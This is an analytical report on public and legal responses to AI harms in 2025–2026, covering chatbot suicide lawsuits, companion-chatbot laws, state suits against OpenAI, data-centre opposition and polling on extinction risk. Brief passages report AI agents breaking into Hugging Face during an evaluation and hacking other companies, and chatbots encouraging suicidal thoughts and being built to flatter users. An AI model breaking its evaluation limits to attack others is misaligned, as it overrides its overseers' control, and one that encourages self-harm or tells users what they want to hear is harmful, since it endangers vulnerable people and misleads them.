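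Users of the app Character.AI design AI characters and talk to them. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, sued the company after his suicide, alleging that one of its characters had drawn him into an abusive emotional relationship. Other families sued too. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025 and agreed to settle several of the suits in January 2026. That month Kentucky sued the company in the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

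In the most prominent case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide that spring. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The company introduced new safety features for teenagers soon after the suit, and Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggests that firms making such changes may have hoped to ward off federal regulation. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but teenagers who use it for homework may end up confiding in it, so legislators writing rules for companion chatbots had to decide whether to include it.

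Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. This scandal was different because the victims were not the chatbot's users.

### Why legislators moved quickly

These cases have the features that Sandman associated with outrage. Each has an identifiable victim, and people tend to respond more strongly to one named person than to a statistic. The victims did not meaningfully choose the risk, since a 14-year-old cannot be expected to weigh the dangers of a chatbot, and the people in the Grok images may never have used Grok. Each case also has a named company to blame, which designed the product and could have changed it.

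Slovic's idea that accidents act as signals also helps explain the reaction to these harms. If a chatbot encourages one child's suicidal thoughts, parents may conclude that its developers do not control what it tells any child. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can think of an example. One heavily reported death can therefore make such deaths seem more common than they are. People also engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and any parent can imagine losing a child.

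Many parents were worried about AI before the Raine case became public. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship.

Trippenbach and colleagues also examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the suicide stories of late August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide". Neither the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development nor that year's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park had produced a similar rise.

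Google Trends measures searches relative to the peak on the graph, so "near zero" does not mean that almost nobody searched. The data also stop too early to show whether the interest lasted. Searches for "AI suicide" had peaked earlier, after news of deaths in Belgium and Florida, but searches for "AI regulation" did not rise similarly, so a death alone does not seem to be enough to raise interest in regulation. The Raine case involved a much more widely used product.

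The day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general wrote to a dozen AI companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal documents in which Meta had allowed its chatbots to "flirt" with children. Meta blamed erroneous notes in a document that it later withdrew. The rise in searches may reflect both the lawsuit and the reports about Meta. Trippenbach and colleagues favour campaigning on such harms, partly because messages about children did well in their tests.

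California's chatbot law also did not begin with the August stories. Legislators proposed it in January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, and New York had already enacted a similar law by the time California's governor signed it in October. The stories probably helped speed up work already under way.

### Which systems the rules cover

| Measure | Position | Systems covered | Main requirements or demands |
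|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Suicide-prevention protocol for all users, extra protections for known minors |
| New York's S 9051 | Passed the legislature in June 2026 | Companion chatbots | No access for under-18s, fines of up to $25,000 per violation |
| GUARD Act, a US Senate bill | Cleared committee in April 2026 | Age checks for AI companions, disclosures for most public chatbots | No companions for under-18s |
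| Britain's Online Safety Act | Extension to chatbots in 2026 | Chatbots generally, including those that talk to one user privately | Duties to deal with illegal content |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Filed in June 2026 | ChatGPT | Penalties, limits on collecting young children's data |
| Eight other states' suits against OpenAI | Filed in October 2026 | ChatGPT and, in some demands, self-improving models | Penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT |

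California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition probably covers ChatGPT, because it does not depend on how a company markets its product. It excludes bots used only for customer service, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants.

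Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give the public a figure that few companies now publish.

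The word "know" limits the law's protection of minors. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar wording in other states' bills. Some safety advocates call this wording a loophole because a company can suspect that a user is a child without officially knowing it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have also been trying to shape state chatbot bills to exempt key products.

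Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) with 18 others from both parties. The original bill would have required everyone to create an account and prove their age before using almost any chatbot. The Judiciary Committee narrowed this requirement to "AI companions", which simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. To qualify, a chatbot must also show lasting affection, engage with users' emotional disclosures, or present itself as a persistent character or being. The committee also raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Most public chatbots would still have to tell every user that they are not human and not licensed professionals.

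The committee also added a limit on the attorney general, who could write rules to enforce the age checks and disclosures but could not use the Act to regulate AI development more broadly. Bereaved parents watched as the committee approved the bill 22–0, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school.

Congress has several competing proposals. A bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz would require "family accounts" through which parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026. Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four different bills, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

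Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew partly out of an earlier child's death, was written for social media and search engines. It covered a chatbot if users could share its output with other users or if it searched the web, but private conversations could fall outside it. After the Grok scandal, the regulator Ofcom could investigate X, but it said the Act did not let it investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The government then extended the Act to close this gap.

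None of the laws or bills in the table depends on how capable a model is. California's law covers a small model that plays a boyfriend in a phone app, but not a frontier model that only helps a laboratory design proteins. It probably would cover the same frontier model inside ChatGPT, but it governs the model's conversations with users, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. California's rule on sexual images would not have stopped the abuse of Grok, because it protects minors who use a chatbot, not children whose photographs an adult uploads.

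### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that the company hid ChatGPT's risks, ignored safety warnings and marketed the product to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). It relies on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and is asking a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from under-13s without parental consent (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026).

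Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that it encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has led people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replies that its protections for young people include parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants industry-wide policies.

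These suits go well beyond harms to children. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Such a restriction would be close to safety regulation and would apply to a frontier model however people use it.

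Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, shows how the two issues became linked. She joined the August 2025 letter about children. A year later she led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Her office's suit in October covered both issues, though her public statement began, "OpenAI is hurting kids".

The states have reason to think such suits work. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, settling claims by nearly every state. But a similar settlement with OpenAI could easily bring money and better controls for teenagers while leaving out the demands about self-improving AI. Consumer protection law deals mainly with what companies sell and what they tell customers, so judges may be reluctant to use it to supervise research on unreleased models.

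### Objections and replies

Age checks worry privacy advocates the most. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed the original GUARD Act, arguing that a company can verify children's ages only by checking everyone's. Databases of identity documents attract hackers, and people may not ask a chatbot about abuse or their immigration status if it could link the conversation to their name. EFF also expects the cost of age checks to favour large companies over small ones.

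The committee's changes partly address this by confining age checks to AI companions and letting companies rely on age information that a bank, phone system or app store already holds. The original bill already banned the sale of verification data. But companies must still check adults, and repeat the checks periodically. OpenAI already predicts users' ages and gives more protective settings to those it is unsure about. This avoids asking everyone for a passport, but some children will be misclassified as adults, and the prediction requires analysing users' data.

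Critics also say the rules cover too much. EFF feared that the original definition of a companion would include ChatGPT and lead cautious companies to stop teenagers from using chatbots for homework help. The new definition is narrower, but a general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and responds to their feelings might still meet it. Courts have struck down or blocked many state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, so a vague definition could lead a court to strike down or block the whole law.

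In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who writes for the technology think tank ITIF, calls for targeted safeguards and parental controls and warns against "moral panic". Ambrose also thinks nearly 100 state bills could create conflicting rules. But parental controls help least when parents do not know their child uses a chatbot or the child is afraid to talk to them.

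A ban could also hurt lonely teenagers who find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a person. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on companions and had few offline friends reported lower well-being. This does not show that companions harm them, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots more, nor does it show that companions help. On this evidence, California's approach, which allows the product but requires a response to users in danger, is easier to defend than New York's ban.

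The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the American privacy group EPIC, would avoid much of the dispute over age by protecting all users, which would also give companies less reason to collect identity documents. It treats chatbots as products, so a company would be liable for a harmful chatbot much as a carmaker is for a faulty airbag. But liability usually follows an injury, and a bereaved family may wait years for a court to decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

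## Why do data centres draw so much opposition?

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software. Developers train AI models and run chatbots in data centres. The largest, which the industry calls hyperscale, can use as much electricity as a city. People who oppose a data centre can point to the field where a company wants to build it, while parents who sue a chatbot company must persuade a court that software contributed to a death.

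### How quickly opposition grew

According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres locally in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. When Gallup asked about a nuclear power plant in nearly the same words, 53% were opposed. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

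The Annenberg Public Policy Center and Navigator, a polling project whose results appear in Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), have each asked Americans the same question twice.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Question | Opposed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | December 2025 | A data centre in the local community | 32 |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | New data centres in the area | 49 |
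| Gallup | March 2026 | Data centres for AI in the area | 71 |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | New data centres in the area | 61 |
| Navigator | September 2026 | A data centre in the local community | 58 |

Gallup and Annenberg polled people at about the same time in the spring, but their results differ by 22 points. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed data centres, which 25% did in the summer, while almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. Gallup's question also mentioned artificial intelligence, and in the experiment by Langer and colleagues, people trusted a system less when it had that label. The level of opposition measured therefore depends heavily on the wording, but opposition rose steeply in both polls that repeated their own question.

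Americans also became more likely to see specific harms from data centres. Between January and August, the share who called them mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, according to *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), which reports a Pew survey of 10,548 adults. The share who called them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and for the quality of life nearby from 30% to 49%. Only 4% thought data centres were mostly good in each of these respects, although many people were unsure.

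In July, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, according to a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). Concern rose most among adults under 30, from 38% to 60%. By October, 78% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 76% thought the same about AI, according to a University of Southern California survey (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

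The uneven split between those who bear the burden and those who benefit explains better than dread risk why data centres are less welcome than nuclear plants. A data centre draws power from the surrounding region to serve users who are mostly elsewhere, while a reactor supplies power to the region around it. Dread risk would make the nuclear plant less welcome, because people associate radiation accidents with reactors and not with data centres.

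### What people object to

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise, which comes mainly from cooling fans and backup generators. About one in five worried about traffic, population growth or losing the land to a data centre, and a similar share worried about higher utility bills or other costs. Supporters mostly cited the economy, and 55% mentioned jobs.

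When Navigator gave people a list of concerns in September, they chose energy use and utility costs most often (44%), followed by water (38%), unreliable electricity (29%), and secrecy and residents' lack of a say (24%). The complaint about secrecy has some basis, since developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements and buy land through companies with unfamiliar names. Some residents don't learn which company is behind a data centre until the plans are nearly complete.

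The reasons people give for opposing data centres don't quite match the attitudes that predict opposition. In Gallup's March poll, 78% of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who did not, a gap of 26 points. The gap between people who did and did not worry about the cost and availability of energy was only eight points. Complaints about bills may be widely shared, while concern for the environment better distinguishes opponents from everyone else.

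### Electricity and bills

The public is right that data centres are using much more electricity. They now account for about 4.5% of American consumption and should account for more than 40% of the growth in demand over the next five years (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). These figures come from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose researchers start with planned purchases of computing equipment and model how much power each device and its cooling will need. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues estimate that data centres could use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the national total, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3% (2026, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, forecasts a similar range of 9% to 17% (2026, *Powering Intelligence 2026*).

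It is less certain whether a data centre raises its neighbours' bills, because it can push prices up or down. It may need new power lines and substations, and a utility can spread that cost over all its customers. The extra demand can also make power scarcer and more expensive. But a large customer helps pay for the existing grid, which lowers everyone else's share.

Both effects are visible in American data. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Its independent monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of one auction, and households pay part of that cost. But a 2025 study by researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less in states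 where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024. The half of Americans who think data centres are bad for energy costs are probably right about some regions and wrong about others, at least until demand outgrows supply in more places.

### Water

Data centres use water mainly for cooling. Evaporative cooling, common in large new facilities, consumes a lot because the water leaves as vapour. American data centres directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and could consume 60 to 110 billion by 2030, according to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). By one estimate, generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023.

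American public water systems supply roughly 39 billion gallons a day, and the data centres directly consume about half a day's supply in a year.

Some campaign claims are hard to reconcile with these estimates. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch warns that AI in the United States could consume more water than 18.5 million households (Food & Water Watch's *Congress*). An average American family uses 300 gallons a day, so this would be about 2 trillion gallons a year. Even if direct use reached 110 billion gallons and the water used for electricity tripled, the total would be about 740 billion gallons.

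However, the national total matters little to a town with a small reservoir. Two-thirds of data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas that already had high water stress, and municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water. The Cornell engineer Fengqi You described this water use as "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive" (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). Residents of dry counties may therefore have more reason to worry than the national figures imply, while those in wet counties may have almost none.

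Public concern differs most from measured environmental impact in comparisons between industries. While 53% of Americans are highly concerned about the environmental impact of AI, only about three in ten are as concerned about air travel or meat production. Yet a Harvard-led study found that 403 hyperscale data centres were responsible for about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 12 months (EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026)), and American domestic flights emit roughly five times as much. The 403 sites use perhaps 40% of all data centre electricity, so the gap between flights and all data centres is smaller. People may also reasonably worry more about an industry that is growing so fast.

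### Why a building is easier to fight than a model

American developers do not need a council's permission to train a model. Training may use computers in several states, and the public usually first hears about a model when the company releases it. Someone who objects has no hearing to attend and no local official who could refuse permission.

A data centre must pass through a series of public decisions before it can be built. The developer needs land, and if the land is zoned for farming, the council usually has to vote to change that, normally after a hearing. The project also needs a grid connection, a water supply and often state environmental permits. Opponents can try to stop it at any of these points, and the officials who decide may owe their seats to a few hundred votes. Delay alone can be enough to stop a project, because a company that needs computing power soon may choose another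 town.

People who live beside a proposed site also find each other easily, because they use the same roads, schools and water supply, and enough of them can attend a council meeting to fill the room.

In the first three months of 2026, local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 projects worth $41 billion, an average of about $2 billion each, by the Water Foundation's count. But nearly 3,000 data centres were in development in the United States, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in another.

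### Seattle

On 5 June 2026, a local television station reported plans for a data centre in downtown Seattle, four days before the city council was due to vote on a temporary ban on new ones (KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium* (2026)). On 9 June, the council voted to pause new large data centres for a year (Seattle DJC's *Seattle puts 1-year pause on new large data centers* (2026)). Seattle was the first major American city to do this.

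*Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026), an article in a local activist outlet, reports that two large projects had entered the permitting process before the moratorium took effect. Washington State generally judges a building application by the rules in force when the developer submits a complete one, so announcing a moratorium in advance gives developers a reason to apply before it starts. Because the moratorium applied only to later applications, climate activists were still trying to delay one of the projects through the permit process in October, four months after the vote.

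### Zeewolde

Meta wanted to build the Netherlands' largest data centre on 166 hectares of farmland in Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people. The data centre would have used up to 1,380 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than 1% of Dutch consumption. Meta pursued the plan through a company called Polder Networks, which added to complaints about secrecy.

Supporters expected jobs and income for the town. Opponents objected to the loss of good farmland and asked why a foreign technology company should take so much renewable electricity when Dutch households and factories also needed it. In December 2021 the council approved the necessary zoning change by 11 votes to 8.

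The opponents then found other officials who could block the project. The national government owned part of the land, so Meta also needed its cooperation. In February 2022 the government announced a nine-month halt to permits for new hyperscale data centres, but Zeewolde's plan was too far advanced to be covered. In March, a local party that opposed the data centre came first in the municipal elections. Days later the Dutch Senate called on the government to use its powers to hold up the project. Meta paused it before the end of the month and abandoned it that summer.

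A fight in one town led the Dutch government to restrict new hyperscale data centres to two areas in the north of the country. This planning rule is about land and electricity, and companies can still run any AI model in the places where building is allowed.

### Moratoriums as of December 2026

By August, at least one city or county in most American states had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton (2026), *Coming to a county near you*). Statewide limits are rarer, though fourteen legislatures had considered them by July (Data Center Watch (2026), *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Maine's legislature approved an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Casper (2026), *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

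New York now has one data centre moratorium in force and a stricter one awaiting a decision. The legislature passed the stricter one, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). For one year, it would stop new permits for data centres with a peak load above 20 megawatts. It would also require environmental assessments, labour protections, and separate electricity and water rates for data centres (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)).

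On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order instead of signing the bill. It pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, about as much as 40,000 American homes. The pause lasts until the state completes a study of data centres' effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026)). The order does not cover local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete, and it exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research (MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*).

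On 2 December, supporters of the legislature's bill were still urging Hochul to sign it (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Once the bill formally reaches her, she has ten days to sign it, veto it, or sign it on condition that the legislature amends it (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill*).

| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
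|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | Pauses state environmental permits at 50 megawatts and above | In force since July |
| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | One-year halt to permits above 20 megawatts, new rates and impact studies | Passed, not yet signed |
| Seattle moratorium | One-year halt to siting large data centres | In force since the summer |
| Maine moratorium | 18-month halt to large data centres | Vetoed in April |
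| Oregon governor's request | Asks the environmental regulator to pause permits | A pause in practice since October |
| Virginia senator's proposal | Three-year statewide halt | Proposed in October |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in the US Congress | Nationwide halt to new AI data centres | Not passed |

DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes the Oregon and Virginia measures. Texas has also paused permits for large data centres, according to Annenberg's summer report.

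Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the national bill. Its moratorium would end only when Congress enacted a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, so the bill uses data centres as leverage to get AI regulated. House Democrats, including two newly elected members, called for its passage on 17 November, two weeks after their party won both chambers of Congress (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026)). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who supports building more data centres, could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

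The administration responded to complaints about electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed at the White House in March 2026. They promised to supply or pay for the new power their data centres need and to cover the cost of connecting them to the grid. Keeping these promises could remove much of the reason for higher bills. But the pledge is voluntary, and state commissions, not the White House, set most household electricity rates, so it will protect households only where utilities and commissions write its terms into contracts and tariffs. It also does not address water use, noise or land use.

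### Opposition to AI, or to an industrial neighbour?

Dislike of AI doesn't seem to be the main reason people oppose local data centres. Between spring and summer, opposition rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, while the share of Americans who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed (42%, then 39%). Heavy users of AI were almost as likely to be opposed (60%) as people who had not used it in the past month (64%), although the non-users were far more pessimistic about AI. In Gallup's survey, few opponents gave AI as their reason.

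Zeewolde supports the same reading, because its residents fought Meta before ChatGPT existed, over a data centre meant largely for social media. New York's order also supports it. The order applies to large data centres regardless of what their computers do, and it exempts Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's universities computing power for AI research.

A poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group that campaigns for clean energy, suggests that voters care how a data centre gets its power. They supported building data centres that run on clean energy by a margin of 25 points (Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026)). The poll dates from early 2026, before most of the rise in opposition, so the margin may be smaller now.

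Other evidence suggests that opposition extends beyond people's own communities. In October about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and opposition to one in their own community was only somewhat higher (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)). Navigator also found that opinion of AI fell as opposition to data centres rose. The share of Americans who viewed AI favourably fell from 49% in December 2025 to 42% by September, while the share who viewed it unfavourably rose from 41% to 51%. The two trends may share a cause, or anger about data centres may be damaging opinion of AI, as the theory of social amplification would predict.

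Distrust of the companies may connect the two. In the University of Southern California survey, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, compared with 59% for the national government. Someone with that view can oppose a data centre without having an opinion of the software it runs. Pollsters could separate these motives by describing a building with the same power and water use to different groups as an AI data centre, an ordinary data centre or a factory, and by varying who owns it.

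So far, the evidence suggests that local opposition comes mainly from concerns about the site and its costs, with distrust of the companies adding to it and hostility to AI probably playing a smaller part. Data centres also connect AI to something people already care about, the cost of living, which includes electricity bills. In September, 60% of Americans named inflation and the cost of living as a priority for the president and Congress, while only 16% named AI.

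## How worried is the public about catastrophic risk?

Most Americans polled in September 2026 said AI could wipe out humanity. Common Dreams' headline was *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day, reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, and may well describe the same poll. Yet few of the residents who fight data centres give AI itself as a reason. They object to the water use, noise and electricity bills.

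These findings are easy to misread because they can reflect different attitudes, all of which headlines tend to call "fear". People can think a catastrophe is possible without thinking it likely, or think it likely without worrying about it from day to day. They can also worry about it when a pollster brings it up but never mention it otherwise.

### Possible, likely, worrying or front of mind

People agree most often with poll questions about what AI "could" do. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity and 22% disagreed, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. That August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence (WIOD's *Poll* (2023)). These polls show that a majority had accepted the possibility more than three years before the headlines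 of September 2026. But agreeing does not mean thinking the outcome is likely, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say that AI could end humanity.

Fewer people say that catastrophe is likely, and the share depends on the wording of the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. But in an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Nothing suggests that Americans became calmer about AI between the two polls. "Destroy humanity" may be the looser phrase, since it can also mean ruining what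 makes people human.

An older American survey by the research group Rethink Priorities asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15% (Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*). A person who says 15% can, without contradiction, tell one pollster that extinction is unlikely and another that they are very concerned about it. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

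YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens between 31 March and 2 April how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The answers are ambiguous, because people could have been rating how terrible extinction would be or how much they expect it. If anything, the poll probably overstates day-to-day worry, because it measured how people felt when asked, not how often they think about the subject.

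Far more respondents to the same survey were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (63%), the erosion of privacy (54%) and job losses (45%) than about extinction. The reinforcement of societal biases ranked lowest of the 15 harms on YouGov's list, but 37% were still very concerned about it, about twice the share for extinction. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports a similar order from an American study in October 2025, in which misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest of 16 concerns.

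The lowest figures come from asking people to name dangers themselves. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the British public would name AI. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%), while 25% would name asteroids or other cosmic events. When a 2023 YouGov poll gave Britons a list and let them pick up to three causes, about 17% picked robots or AI.

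Elsey and Moss's respondents mostly filled in all three spaces, whereas people given the list seem to have ticked about two causes each. The written format should therefore have raised every score, as it did for climate change (58% against 38%), but AI scored lower than it did on the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people either do not think of AI until a pollster mentions it, or think of it but feel silly writing it down.

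These British surveys are also old, but an American one from August 2025 gave a similar result to the British list. Asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war (YouGov (2025)). Two months earlier, 43% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race.

Jain's poll gives the closest comparison, because the same voters answered both questions. In it, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without putting AI in their top two. So about 2 in 27 of those who thought extinction likely (7%) made AI a priority, compared with about 4 in 73 of everyone else (5%). Rounding makes these shares rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats AI as a pressing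 issue. The phrase "don't care" in the article's title is probably too harsh, since someone may put rent and health care first because they can't see what their vote would do about extinction.

### Has worry grown since 2023?

Polls with different wording can't show a trend, which rules out most of the comparisons that journalists and campaigners make. YouGov, however, has used the same question since April 2023, when it asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). Concern reached its low point in late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*) and rose again in 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

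| Survey of Americans | Very or somewhat concerned (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46 | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43 | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 36 | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37 | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43 | YouGov |
| March–April 2026 | 45 | YouGov |

Americans' worry about extinction fell by ten points after the first shock of ChatGPT, then rose again, and by the spring of 2026 it was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier. The later samples have margins of error of about four points, so the small differences in the table aren't meaningful, but the dip and the recovery are probably real.

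Naming AI in a survey question may raise reported concern by a few points. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned when asked about AI. Since AI is a technology, the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

The Seismic Foundation is credited with two contradictory claims about the trend, that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% and that it has fallen from 67% to 36%. Trippenbach and colleagues make the first claim and illustrate it with a 2023 survey by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Seismic's own June 2025 survey of five countries. These surveys covered different populations, so their similar percentages do not establish that concern held steady.

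The reported fall is harder to believe. A single survey in June 2025 cannot show a change over time, so at least one of the two numbers must come from elsewhere. A drop of 31 points would also be three times the widest swing in the YouGov series. The comparison seems to be between two different questions, perhaps one about losing control and one about extinction, which people answer very differently. Neither comparison establishes a trend, though "steady" comes closer to describing responses to the repeated American question between 2023 and early 2026.

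### The break-in and the resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, a senior safety researcher who had been Coxon's colleague put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered the news, according to SmarterArticles.

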